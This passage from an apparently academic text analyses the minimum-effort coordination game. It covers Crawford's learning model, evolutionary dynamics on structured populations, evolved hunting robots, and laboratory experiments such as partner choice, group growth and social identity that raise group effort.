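For a large group playing the minimum-effort game, the rule is

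eᵢ(t) = β × m(t − 1) + (1 − β) × eᵢ(t − 1) + ζᵢ(t)

where eᵢ(t) is player i's effort in round t. The other terms are:

- m(t − 1), the minimum that the experimenters announced after the previous round.
- β, a number between 0 and 1, which is the weight players give to that announcement.
- ζᵢ(t), a personal shock, which is zero on average and independent of everyone else's. Its typical size measures strategic uncertainty, and it shrinks with experience.

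If β is 1/4, a player who chose 6 and then saw a minimum of 2 will aim for 5. Crawford interprets this as full adjustment to the player's best estimate rather than reluctance to change, since one announced minimum is only part of what the player knows. With β = 1, players would match the last minimum. If β falls over time so that every past round counts equally, the rule becomes a standard learning model called fictitious play.

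The shock represents differences in how people interpret the same evidence. After a minimum of 2, one player may think the group's effort is falling, while another may think somebody made a mistake. Each player's first-round effort is a common starting level plus a shock. The model rounds all efforts to whole numbers to match the experiment.

### Why large groups slide

Without shocks after the first round, the minimum would never change. Players above it would move part of the way down each round, without going below it, until everyone ended up at the first round's minimum. With shocks, a single player can lower the minimum by choosing an effort below it.

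Suppose that 14 players are above the minimum and each has a 5 percent chance of undershooting it in the next round. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 percent, so the minimum falls in 51 percent of rounds. Crawford gives the result for several other probabilities:

| Chance that each player undershoots | Chance that the minimum falls |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
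| 8% | 69% |
| 10% | 77% |

In the first stage of the original experiment, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it could, or 69 percent. That matches an 8 percent chance that any given player goes below the current minimum, although with only 13 rounds, anything from about 3 to 16 percent would also fit. The minimum rises only if everyone at it moves up and nobody else comes down to it. This happened in only 1 of 102 rounds, and the minimum rose by one unit.

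The size of the slide depends on how spread out the players' efforts are. If 15 efforts come from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean. When everyone moves a fraction β of the way towards it, average effort falls in each round by

β × 1.74 × standard deviation of efforts

The students' first choices had a standard deviation of about 1.5, and Crawford estimates β at 0.25 for these groups, so average effort should fall by about 0.65 in the next round. The slide slows as players learn to predict one another. Adding up all the rounds gives

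final effort = starting level − 1.74 × β × S

where S is the sum of the standard deviations in every round. The estimated starting level was 5.45. S was hard to estimate but very unlikely to be below 10, which is what the first round's spread would add up to if it lasted for six or seven rounds. Final effort should therefore be at most 5.45 − 4.35 = 1.10.

In Crawford's example of a faculty meeting, members who hate waiting arrive a little later each time. Eventually they can predict when the others will arrive, but by then they are all coming later than any of them wanted.

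### Why re-matched pairs and median groups do not slide

When payoffs depend on the median, the 1.74 in the formula becomes zero, because shocks are as likely to push the median up as down. Crawford counts 195 rounds of the median games, including variants and repeats, and the median never changed while a group played under one set of payoffs.

When players are paired with changing partners, the game works like a median game, because at c = 1/2 a player's best reply is the population's median effort. But players see only their own pair's minimum, so a player who chose that minimum has to realise that the partner may well have chosen more. Crawford notes that if players instead assumed their partner had chosen the minimum, their shocks would tend to pull effort down here too.

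The same reasoning extends to other costs. If efforts are normally distributed, the best reply when partners change is about 0.67 standard deviations above the average at c = 1/4 and the same distance below it at c = 3/4. Efforts should therefore drift up at the low cost and down at the high cost, then level off as the shocks fade, roughly as they did in Goeree and Holt's sessions.

An auction can make effort drift upward even when c = 1/2 is irrelevant. In a 1993 experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. The most optimistic people tend to win, and the median of the top nine is the fifth-highest of all 18, well above the median of the whole group. All eight groups reached an effort of 7. Crawford attributes about half of the improvement to this drift and half to what players inferred from high bids, since nobody would pay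 a high price and then choose a low effort.

### How play locks in

Once the shocks have died away, nothing in the model moves a group from the effort it has reached. Crawford proves that if the variances of the shocks add up to a finite total over all rounds, everyone almost certainly converges on one common effort and stays there. Variances that fall in proportion to 1/t², where t is the round number, meet this condition, but variances that fall in proportion to 1/t do not, because their total grows without limit. Crawford estimated the decline separately for each treatment and found it fast enough for groups to settle permanently on one effort in all but one treatment.

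Early shocks have permanent effects. Two groups of the same size and with the same effort cost can end at very different effort levels because someone in one of them happened to be pessimistic in the second round. The model gives a range of likely outcomes for each treatment, whereas a logit equilibrium gives only one. This helps explain why Goeree and Holt's sessions at the same cost differed so much, and why groups of three ended at effort levels across the whole scale.

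The model predicts that medians will change more than they did in van Huyck and colleagues' median games. It predicts that the first median will account for 46 percent of the variation in final medians in the main version of the game, 58 percent when a higher median brings no reward, and 81 percent when anyone who misses the median gets nothing. Yet all 12 groups ended their first set of rounds at the median they had started with. Crawford concludes that this small sample somewhat overstates the influence of history. Another possibility is that the fitted model is too noisy.

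Groups could also move away from an effort level after settling on it. When the experimenters switched a group playing the median game to a different payoff table, its median often jumped, for example from 4 to 7, even though the old effort was still an equilibrium. In the sequences that Crawford lists, this happened in 8 of the 12 groups, and the median never fell at a switch. He suggests that a change of rules lets people coordinate when they experiment. The learning rule doesn't predict these jumps, since a group that has settled on 4 has no reason to try anything else.

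### Beliefs in place of mutations

Several rival theories are special cases of this model. They differ in how much players disagree at the start and in what happens to that disagreement afterwards.

| Theory | Differences at the start | Later shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium from the first round | None | None |
| Evolution without errors | Yes | None |
| Rare mistakes in the very long run | Yes | Tiny, but they never stop |
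| Crawford's learning model | Large | Shrink gradually to zero |

Researchers can therefore use the data to choose between the theories that fit the form of the equation. The estimates for van Huyck and colleagues' treatments generally support the last row.

In the learning model, differences in belief introduce efforts below the current minimum, as mutations do in whole-group evolution. Low effort then spreads in whole-group evolution because it earns more than the rest, while players in the learning model reduce their effort because they have read the payoff table and know that extra effort would be wasted.

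The two explanations also predict different speeds. In evolution without errors, the slide is slower when the effort cost c is low, but Crawford's formula doesn't include c.

When effort became costly again after the free rounds, the students' choices showed how much they relied on the payoffs. Almost all of them had chosen 7 in the last free round, but in the first round at the old cost only 25 percent chose 7, and 37 percent chose 1. Anyone who copied the previous round's successful players would have stayed at 7. The learning rule doesn't explain the sudden drop either, unless it restarts with new beliefs when the cost changes.

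### Learning only from one's own earnings

Reinforcement learning requires much less knowledge. In the version that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed in 1995, players become more likely to repeat a choice the more it earned them, without working out what the other choices would have earned. The model describes behaviour quite well in many experiments where the players' interests conflict.

Reinforcement learning is far too slow in the minimum-effort game. A student who chooses 7 when the minimum is 1 earns 10 cents. The payoff table shows that choosing 1 would have earned 70 cents, but a reinforcement learner learns only from the 10 cents and still has six other numbers to try. Crawford describes the adjustments as "an order of magnitude too slow" for van Huyck and colleagues' games. Changing the parameters to speed up learning doesn't solve the problem, because it upsets the balance between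 the systematic and random parts of the adjustment.

Roth found that the model matched the behavior of large groups much better with "common learning," in which everyone adjusts as if they had made the most successful choice in the group. In a whole-group minimum game, that choice is always the lowest effort in the group, which is also the best reply for everyone who chose a higher one. Common learning therefore improves the fit by giving reinforcement learners much of the information that players in Crawford's model get from the payoff table.

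### Learning from small samples

The small samples in the model by Arigapudi and colleagues offer an explanation for personal shocks. Players who happen to sample different past rounds reach different conclusions, even though they all reason in the same way, and a single bad round can put some of them off high effort.

Their appendix also covers players who see individual choices instead of group minimums. Suppose a player has seen k choices, one of which was low. The player then estimates the chance that any one person chooses high effort as (k − 1)/k, and the chance that all n − 1 others do as ((k − 1)/k)^(n − 1). High effort is worthwhile only if this second chance exceeds c. At c = 1/2, a player who has seen one low choice still chooses high effort if they have seen at least 3 choices in total in a pair, 4 in a group of three, or 21 in a group of 15.

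In large groups, even fairly well-informed players can overreact to a rare low choice. If some players each judge by a sample of ten choices, a rare low choice has ten chances to appear in each sample. In groups of 15 at c = 1/2, high effort becomes unstable once more than a tenth of the population judges this way. Low effort stays stable at this cost and group size as long as some players sample more than one choice.

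For two-player games with two choices, Arigapudi and colleagues prove that a population almost always ends up coordinating if everyone uses the same sample size and that size is larger than one. A mixture of small and large samples can prevent this, because players with small samples react to every stray choice, while players with large samples stay with the choice that is best on average.

In the minimum-effort game, such a mixture may be fragile if the group is large. Suppose that, in groups of 15 at c = 1/2, some players judge by the others' minimum in a single round and the rest know the true averages. A new calculation shows that both efforts survive near the high-effort state only if the first kind make up about 7 to 10 percent of the population, a range that a real group is unlikely to fall within. With fewer of them, low effort dies out when play starts near that state. With more,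 the well-informed players also give up high effort.

Unlike Crawford, Arigapudi and colleagues assume that newcomers with little information keep arriving. They add that people tend to trust small samples too much. Constant arrivals are more typical of a housing market, with its first-time buyers, than of a laboratory session.

### Tests of how people adjust

Most evolutionary models assume that people switch only from choices that earn less to choices that earn more, a property economists call sign-preservation. Best-reply dynamics have this property, and so does Schlag's imitation rule when players compare average earnings, but logit choice does not.

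In *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Stephenson (2018) tested the assumption in a game between attackers and defenders. Each attacker chose one of two targets and earned more if few defenders were guarding it, while defenders earned more by guarding the target under attack. The bonus for choosing the same target as others on one's own side was zero, weak or strong. Players could change targets at any moment, and their earnings accumulated continuously.

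The only equilibrium was the same in all three versions, with each side split evenly between the targets. Standard tests of evolutionary stability class it as unstable with any bonus, weak or strong. Models that follow play over time predict that a stronger bonus leads to wider cycles around the even split. As these models predict, behaviour stayed close to the even split with no bonus or a weak one and moved far from it with a strong one.

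But the players often switched to targets that were earning less. Some of these switches may have been mistakes, and others may have been guesses about which target the other side would move to. A model that allows only switches to better-earning choices leaves out this common behaviour.

Other experiments that Stephenson describes give evolutionary models mixed support. In the hawk–dove game, being aggressive is the better choice only against an opponent who yields. Oprea and colleagues found that players drawn from a single population settled near a mixture of the two choices, while players from two separate populations came close to specialising, with one population aggressive and the other yielding. Evolutionary stability predicts both results. Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez later found systematic departures from the replicator dynamics in games of this type, in the direction that logit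 choice predicts.

Lim and Neary's experiment is closer to Crawford's model because it used coordination games, although different populations preferred different outcomes. Players frequently chose the best reply to the previous round. They departed from it less often when its payoff was higher, which counts against a constant mutation rate. The other choice's payoff made no difference, which fits poorly with the logit rule, in which mistakes depend on the difference between the two payoffs.

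None of these experiments used the minimum-effort game. Crawford reports that in van Huyck and colleagues' data, players on average moved only part of the way towards the effort that would have earned them the most, by an amount roughly proportional to the distance. This supports the main part of his rule. But the slide in effort depends on exceptions to this pattern, because a player who drops below everyone else's effort earns less than by matching the lowest of them.

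### What the model predicts and what it fits

The predicted direction of drift follows from how payoffs depend on other people's choices, whatever the estimates turn out to be, as long as players disagree at first and respond to what they see. Choices should fall further in larger groups when payoffs depend on the minimum, and should have no tendency to rise or fall when payoffs depend on the median.

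The final levels are mostly fitted, because Crawford estimated the starting level, β and the shocks separately for each treatment from the data the model is supposed to explain. The figure of 1.10 for large groups also rests on a rough lower limit for S. Applying the estimates from one group size to others is a harder test. The table does this with the estimates for groups of 15, setting S at 10. The calculation is new, and it ignores the limits of the effort scale.

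| Players in group | Average distance of lowest effort below the mean | Predicted final effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.27 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.49 standard deviations | 1.7 |
| 15 | 1.74 standard deviations | 1.1 |

The predicted order is right, and 3.3 is a reasonable average for groups of three, whose results ranged from 1 to 7. The prediction for groups of six is somewhat high, since 80 percent of them had reached a minimum of 1 by the fifth round, but a larger S would lower the prediction. The model doesn't apply to pairs that stay together, because it assumes that players ignore their influence on others. It also has trouble explaining the Copenhagen experiment, where announcing ten more rounds was enough to raise effort in groups that had already had ten rounds to get to know each other.

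The largest gap in the rule as written is that, for a fixed group, it predicts the same decline in effort whether the cost of effort is low or high. But Myung and Romero's groups of four ended at far lower effort when the cost was high.

A small addition, uncertainty about the other players' efforts, could account for the difference. Suppose a player thinks the lowest effort among the others is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5. Going from 3 to 4 then raises the player's payoff with probability 2/3, and going from 4 to 5 does so with probability 1/3. The player's best choice is 5 at c = 0.05, 4 at c = 1/2 and 3 at c = 0.9. Once the player is sure that the minimum will be 4, the best choice is 4 at all three costs. So cost can push efforts up or down while players are unsure of one another, and lock-in preserves the result once they are sure.

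Crawford's full equation includes a term that could represent this push. The term is a shift common to all players, and it must fade to zero. In most of his analysis, he sets it to zero after the first round. Van Huyck and colleagues used only one positive cost, so we can't tell from their data how the shift should vary with c.

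## Population structure and the evolution of high effort

In most of the evolutionary models so far, a player is equally likely to meet anyone in the population. Real people mostly deal with colleagues, neighbours and friends, and they can often leave a group that is doing badly. This could matter a good deal when the effort cost c is high. At c = 3/4, high effort earns more than low effort only if more than three-quarters of a player's partners also choose high effort. Even when high effort is rare in the population, this can happen if high-effort players mostly meet one another.

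### Groups that people can join and leave

Li and colleagues extended their model of selection and mutation to a population divided into groups called sets. The method comes from *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009), which used it to study cooperation. A set could be an island, a workplace or everyone who shares some visible trait. The N players are spread over M sets, and each plays the two-player game with every other member of their own set and nobody else.

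Reproduction works as in the earlier model, except that a newcomer usually inherits the parent's set as well as the parent's effort. Successful sets therefore grow. Among people, this would mean copying a successful person's effort and joining that person's set. Occasionally the newcomer joins a random set instead. The migration rate v is the expected number of such moves per generation.

High-effort players benefit from clustering because their offspring start out in the same set, where they meet one another and earn high payoffs. But low-effort players can enter a set by mutation or migration. At c = 3/4, a lone low-effort player earns more than the others only if the set has fewer than five members, by the same arithmetic as Crawford's condition for small populations. In bigger sets, low effort can still spread by chance, which has a large effect when selection is weak. Migration breaks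 up clusters of high-effort players, but it also lets some of them start again in an empty set.

Li and colleagues calculate when a higher effort is more common than a lower one in the long run. If selection is weak, mutation is rare and v is much larger than 1/(1 − c), the condition for c above 1/2 is

M > (2c − 1)v / (2(1 − c))

At c = 3/4 this becomes M > v, so there must be more sets than migrants per generation.

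A shortcut that is not in their paper leads to the same condition. Two players may be in the same set because they descend from the same recent ancestor and neither line has moved since, or because migration happened to bring them together. When v is large, the odds of common descent against coincidence are M to v, so a share r = M/(M + v) of a player's set-mates are relatives. Suppose that relatives choose the same effort and that half of everyone else chooses high effort. A high-effort player then meets high effort with probability r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, and high effort has the higher expected payoff if this probability is greater than c. Substituting M/(M + v) for r gives the formula above. At c = 3/4, more than half of a player's partners must be relatives.

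The formula is only an approximation for high migration. Solving Li and colleagues' full condition for rare mutation gives the smallest number of sets that favours high effort:

| Migrants per generation (v) | c = 0.6 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | Impossible |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | Impossible |
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 94 |
| 20 | 7 | 26 | 118 |
| 100 | 27 | 106 | 431 |

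High effort evolves most easily at intermediate migration rates. With almost no migration, everybody soon descends from one ancestor and lives in that ancestor's set, so the population is effectively well mixed. With very frequent migration, members of the same set are seldom close relatives. At c = 3/4, high effort needs the fewest sets when there are about four migrants per generation, and even then it needs 12 rather than the 5 estimated from the simple formula. More frequent mutation raises the number of sets needed.

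Li and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 players. When c was above 1/2, average effort rose steeply with the number of sets until there were about 100, then levelled off slightly above one half. The levelling off makes sense because, with ten migrants per generation, a standard formula from population genetics (which ignores selection) implies that 100 players occupy only about 25 sets at any time, however many are available.

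This model would also produce an average of one half if payoffs had no effect. The sets therefore cancelled the disadvantage of costly effort but did very little more. The simulated populations were far from coordinating on the best outcome, although Li and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why people sometimes do so even when effort is very costly.

### Fixed networks

Two years earlier, Iyer and colleagues had found that population structure made almost no difference. They ran their game with small errors on five kinds of network:

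- a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else
- a random network in which each player has ten neighbours
- a scale-free network, in which players average ten neighbours but a few have far more
- a square grid with four neighbours per player
- a square grid with eight neighbours per player

Players met and copied only their neighbours, yet the threshold cost stayed at 1/2 on all five networks.

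The one exception was the game without smoothing on the two grids. Effort in this game usually changes less sharply with cost than in the smoothed game, but on the grids it fell just as sharply. Iyer and colleagues tentatively attributed this to clustering, meaning that a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because clustering is zero on a grid with four neighbours, where the players to the north and east of a given player are not linked, and as high as it can be on a complete network. In *Evolutionary dynamics of the traveler's dilemma and minimum-effort coordination games* (2014), Iyer and Killingback examined clustering more closely and added networks taken from real data. They again found that simulated behaviour agreed well with the experiments.

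### Why the two models disagree

One general result covers both sets and networks. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review work showing that when selection is weak, a single number σ captures how a population's structure affects the contest between two strategies. It measures how much weight meetings between players of the same kind carry, compared with meetings between players of different kinds. Per unit of difference between the efforts, two high-effort players each earn 1 − c more than two low-effort players do. When the two kinds meet, the high-effort player earns c less than the partner. High effort is therefore more common if

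σ(1 − c) > c

In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, which gives the usual threshold of 1/2. For a large network in which everyone has k neighbours, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) under one particular rule of imitation, and the threshold works out as

c < 1/2 + 1/(2k)

The threshold is 0.625 with four neighbours and 0.55 with ten, so even a rule under which structure matters moves it only slightly on networks like these. On a star, where one central player is linked to everybody else, σ is 1 and the structure has no effect.

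Under that rule, a player who revises looks at all the neighbours and copies one with probability proportional to that neighbour's success. Iyer and colleagues' players instead compared themselves with one random neighbour at a time. Raducha and San Miguel simulated a similar rule, in which a player may copy a random neighbour who earned more, and found that populations settled on the risk-dominant choice however many neighbours each player had. In the minimum-effort game that again means a threshold of 1/2. But when players copied whichever neighbour had earned the most, populations on fairly sparse networks could settle on the payoff-dominant choice even though it was riskier. The advantage shrank as the networks gained links and disappeared once everyone was linked to everyone.

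A small example shows how the copying rule can matter. Suppose players stand in a ring, each with two neighbours on either side, and a long block of high-effort players borders a long block of low-effort ones. The high-effort player at the border has two high-effort neighbours out of four, and the next one in has three. The low-effort player at the border sees both of them. If players copy the best earner they see, this low-effort player will switch to high effort as long as c is below 3/4, because the second high-effort player then earns more than any low-effort player. The high-effort player at the border won't switch, because it sees high-effort players further inside the block who earn even more. But if players compare themselves with a random neighbour and c is above 1/2, the high-effort player at the border will often see a low-effort neighbour who earned more, and switch to low effort.

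In the set model, players can copy anybody. *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak, 2009) gives a formula for σ that covers sets. The formula applies only if everyone competes equally for reproduction, even though they interact only locally. A successful set can therefore attract players from the whole population. On a network, high effort can spread only at the edge of a high-effort cluster, where high-effort players earn least. This difference is probably the main reason Li and colleagues found an effect of structure and Iyer and colleagues didn't, though their models also differ in how mutation works.

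Networks can matter more when players can change them. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008) simulated a stag hunt in which players could drop ties and form new ones. Players with the same strategy formed dense, stable clusters, and the population could coordinate this way. Letting people choose their partners also raises effort in laboratory groups.

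A fixed network may also limit how much effort is worthwhile. In *Minimum Effort Games on Networks* (Harkins, 2016), each player chooses one effort level for all their relationships, and the payoff from each relationship depends on the lower of the two partners' efforts. In the best equilibrium, a player's effort equals the largest number k for which they belong to a group whose members each have at least k partners within it. Players with many partners therefore have no reason to work hard if those partners have few partners themselves.

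### Robots that adjust to each other

Population structure helps high-effort players find partners who already play high effort. Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, studied what happens if a player can change what its partner does. They simulated pairs of robots hunting in a walled arena, each steered by a small neural network. Each robot earned 125 points for catching a boar together, 250 for catching a stag together, and nothing for attacking alone.

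Bernard and colleagues first ran evolution in 30 separate populations of 20 robots for 3,000 generations with stags worth nothing, so that every robot evolved to hunt boars. They then restored the value of stags and let evolution run for another 6,000 generations. In every generation, the best ten robots in each population survived and ten mutants replaced the rest, so chance had little influence on selection.

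| Setting | Populations that switched to stags |
|---|---|
| One boar and one stag | 0 of 30 |
| Nine boars and nine stags | 12 of 30 |
| Nine of each, and partners could evolve different roles | 22 of 30 |

With one animal of each kind, a mutant that preferred the stag lost its partner. With nine of each, even two boar hunters had to attack the same boar, so the robots evolved ways of staying together. In the 12 populations that switched, partners circled each other on the way to their prey. When Bernard and colleagues allowed a robot's neural network to duplicate, so that the two partners could use different copies, one robot came to lead and the other to follow.

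These habits evolved for hunting boars, but they also removed the barrier to hunting stags. If a mutation draws a leader towards stags, the follower comes too, so even a slight preference is an advantage. Two uncoordinated robots that each pick the stag 10 percent of the time will go to different animals in 18 percent of hunts, whereas a leader with the same preference never loses its follower. The benefit of a slight preference matters because mutants with a strong one were rare. Among 100,000 mutants of a boar hunter, only 192 chose stags more than 1 percent of the time, and none always did.

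The payoffs made it easier to leave the inefficient equilibrium than it would be in a minimum-effort game with a high effort cost. Hunting the stag was the better choice if the partner did so with a probability above one third, which corresponds to c = 1/3, so the efficient choice was also risk-dominant. The experiment shows that responsive partners can leave an inefficient equilibrium, but not whether they can do so when c is high.

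If a partner matches a rise in effort with probability q, a player who raises effort by one unit gains q − c on average. In principle, then, a reliable enough follower makes high effort worthwhile at any cost c below 1. The follower also benefits, because matching the higher effort earns an extra 1 − c. In a group of n, all the others have to follow, so the condition becomes qⁿ⁻¹ > c. This extension to the minimum-effort game is new, and it fits the contrast between lasting pairs and large groups better than either model of population structure does.

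### Real groups and a possible test

The set model describes the classic experiments poorly, because their subjects couldn't leave their group or see how other groups were doing. It better fits a region with many small firms, where workers move to successful employers and pick up the habits they find there. But members of a set play in pairs, and low effort would invade much more easily than in the model if everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the whole firm. Fixed networks suit people tied to particular neighbours or suppliers, but their predictions depend on an imitation rule that nobody has measured in this game.

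The robots most closely resemble partners who can watch each other work. In the usual experiment, subjects choose without seeing each other's effort, so a subject who raises effort first has to accept a loss for at least one round before anyone can follow.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having pairs play at c = 3/4, where effort fell when Goeree and Holt re-matched people across the whole room. Sixty people would be divided among 15 groups and play random partners within their own group. Between rounds, they could change groups, and the experimenter would also move some people at random. If everyone revises about once a round, the set model favours high effort with four random moves per round, but not with one or with 40.

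Half of the sessions would show players what everyone in the room earned, and the other half would show only what their own group earned. If sets favor high effort because players copy others across the whole population, high effort should spread only when players can see everyone's earnings. The predictions assume weak selection, so they give the direction of the effect but not its size, and the experiment might need many sessions to detect it.

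A simpler experiment would test responsiveness. Players would change partners every round, which rules out teaching, and in some sessions they could see their partner's effort and adjust their own until time ran out. If effort rose at c = 3/4 in those sessions and fell in the others, responsiveness would be enough to explain the rise without population structure.

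## Experiments in which groups reach high effort

In the plain minimum-effort game, people start in a group of fixed size, don't communicate and can't choose their partners. Experimenters have changed each of these conditions, and high effort then becomes much more common, even in groups of 12 or 24. The changes affect what players expect of one another at the start, the effective cost of effort, the information players get, or who plays with whom.

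### Growing a group from a pair

Pairs who stay together usually reach the highest effort, so Weber tried building groups of 12 by starting with a pair. Two students first played the dollar game for five or six rounds, with every payoff 40 cents lower. The others then joined on a schedule that everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier play.

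When the nine informed groups first reached 12 members, the minimum was 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the rest. In all three uninformed groups, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

Giving newcomers information as a group grows changes their starting beliefs. If ten newcomers were each as likely to choose 7 as van Huyck and colleagues' students were in their first round, all ten would choose it about once in 120,000 attempts. In the uninformed sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 the first time they played.

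The comparison with groups that began at full size is weaker than it appears from these figures. In their fourth round with 12 players, five of the nine informed groups had a minimum above 1, compared with one of five ordinary groups. With each session counted as one observation, the p-value is about 0.1. Still, nobody had previously seen a group of 12 hold a minimum of 7 without talking to each other.

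The speed at which a group grows also seems to matter. In a later experiment, Weber let a student manager decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 at minimums of 6 and 7.

### Choosing partners

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) let players drop people who chose low effort. In each of 30 rounds, members of a group chose an effort and marked the people they wanted to play with. Two people interacted only if each had marked the other. The experimenters took each player's payoff from the dollar table, using the lowest effort among the player and their partners, then multiplied it by the share of the other members the player was interacting with.

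| Groups of eight | Fixed groups | Free choice of partners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 |
| Average effort, first round | 5.66 | 5.99 |
| Average effort, all rounds | 4.00 | 6.85 |
| Average minimum, all rounds | 2.93 | 6.27 |

Nine of the ten groups that could freely choose partners reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds. Groups of 24 did just as well when they could choose partners, but their effort fell when they couldn't.

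Group size was no obstacle because excluding a low player costs the others less in a larger group. Suppose seven of eight players choose 7 and the last chooses 1. A player at 7 who keeps the low player as a partner earns 10 cents. A player at 7 who drops that person has six of seven possible partners and earns six sevenths of $1.30, or $1.11. In a group of 24, dropping one person costs only 1/23 of the payoff. The low player, who could count on 70 cents in the ordinary game, earns nothing if everyone else refuses to interact.

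Players used this power selectively. They dropped a partner 38.5 percent of the time when that partner had chosen a lower effort than they and all their other partners had. They dropped only 0.6 percent of the partners who had at least matched their effort. Of the low-effort players who lost a partner, 73 percent chose a higher effort in the next round. Slightly more than half of all exclusions reduced the excluder's earnings in the short run, so players were not just protecting that round's payoff.

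Free choice therefore changes who meets whom and removes the guaranteed payoff from low effort. Riedl and colleagues prove that, with or without free choice, the only stochastically stable outcome is for everyone to interact with everyone at the lowest effort. In the groups with free choice, nearly everyone did end up interacting with everyone else, but at the highest effort. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which larger groups were more productive and people could leave or merge their groups. Large, efficient groups also formed in most of the communities in that study.

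### Caring about fellow members

Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, argue that a shared identity lowers the effective cost of effort. In their model, each player gives a weight of 1 − α to their own payoff and α to the average payoff of the other members. Everybody receives the same minimum, so its total weight is still 1. The player's own effort cost, however, now counts only in part:

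utility = minimum − (1 − α)c × own effort − αc × average effort of the others

The player has no control over the last term, and so behaves as if effort cost (1 − α)c instead of c. The potential function favours high effort when n times the cost is below 1. Putting in the reduced cost gives Chen and Chen's condition:

c < 1 / [n(1 − α)]

For pairs at c = 3/4, the condition holds when α is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the effective cost is 1/2, the usual threshold for two players.

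The same condition gives the weight that larger groups would need. The last column of the table, a rearrangement that isn't in their paper, shows how much a player must value a dollar going to each of the other members.

| Group | Needed weight on the others' average payoff (α) | Needed value of a dollar to each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 players, c = 3/4 | 0.33 | 50 cents |
| 3 players, c = 1/2 | 0.33 | 25 cents |
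| 7 players, c = 1/2 | 0.71 | 42 cents |
| 15 players, c = 1/2 | 0.87 | 46 cents |

The amount per person hardly rises after seven players, because each additional member also benefits from a higher minimum. But a player in a group of 15 who just meets the condition still needs to be 82 percent sure that each of the others will choose high effort for it to be the better choice. That is less than the usual 95 percent, but far more than first choices in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups would justify.

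To test the idea, Chen and Chen ran 18 sessions of 12 people each at c = 3/4. People chose efforts from 110 to 170 and had a new random partner in each of 50 rounds. In some sessions, they only drew an envelope that put them in a red or a green group. In others, each group then spent up to ten minutes working out by online chat whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. They had not yet heard about the minimum-effort game, so they couldn't use the chat to agree on an effort.

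| Average effort, last five rounds | Partners from own group | Partners from the other group | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 148 | 157 | 133 |
| Colours and painting problem | 166 | 134 | 133 |

With colours alone, the differences were not statistically significant, and people chose more effort with the other group than with their own. After the painting problem, effort converged towards the highest level in all three sessions with partners from the same group. Over all 50 rounds, players in these sessions chose about 24 units more effort than players in sessions without groups.

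First choices were nearly the same across treatments. That fits a change in effective cost better than a change in starting beliefs, because first choices didn't depend on the actual cost in Goeree and Holt's repeated game either. Effort may also have risen because people who played within their own group met the same partners more often, since they had five possible partners instead of the 11 in sessions without groups. But they also had five possible partners with colours alone, where effort rose much less.

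Whether caring was the cause is less certain. Chen and Chen fitted α to each session's choices and got an average of 0.83 for partners who had solved the problem together, compared with 0.31 and 0.41 in the two sets of sessions without groups. However, α was 0.87 in one session without groups and 0.94 in one with partners from the other group. α fitted this way will be high wherever effort was high, whatever the reason. The model also predicts less effort than the result it is meant to explain. With about as much noise as Goeree and Holt estimated, it predicts an average of only 159 even when α is 1. In a survey afterwards, participants in all the treatments rated their attachment to their own group at about 4 out of 10 on average, and roughly 70 percent said that a partner from a different group would not have changed their effort.

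Chen and Chen extend the argument to an experiment by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, in which two groups of seven competed in the dollar game. The group with the higher minimum earned the normal payoffs and the other earned nothing. If the groups tied, everyone earned half the normal payoffs. Average effort was 5.3, compared with 3.6 without competition. When the winners received a bonus and the losers faced no penalty, average effort was 4.5. Telling the groups each other's minimum without making them compete had no effect.

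Rivalry may well have made people care more about their own side, but the prize is a simpler explanation. Suppose both groups have a minimum of 4, and only one player in one of the groups chose 4. In the ordinary game, that player would gain 10 cents by moving up to 5. Under competition, the same move would break the tie and raise the player's payoff from half of $1.00 to the full $1.10, a gain of 60 cents.

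### Auctioned places and binding promises

In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's 1993 auction, where 18 people bid for nine places in the median game, every group ended at an effort of 7. Kim (1994) reports in *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication* that the first prices were between $0.95 and $1.24, and the first median was below 7 in all but one case. Price and median then rose together until a place cost about $1.29 or $1.30, nearly all that a player could earn at the best equilibrium. The auction changes both who plays and what the players know about one another.

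Kim shows that this can happen without foresight. In his model, one player at a time switches to a best reply, and each player has a plan for what to do at every possible price. If the price is now $1.09 and everyone who wins a place chooses 5, a plan for $1.29 doesn't affect earnings, so it can change freely. Enough players may drift towards planning to choose 7 at $1.29 to make bidding $1.29 and choosing 7 the best reply for the rest. Once everyone does this, each winner makes a cent and nobody gains by changing. Kim expected an auction to make the minimum game efficient in the same way.

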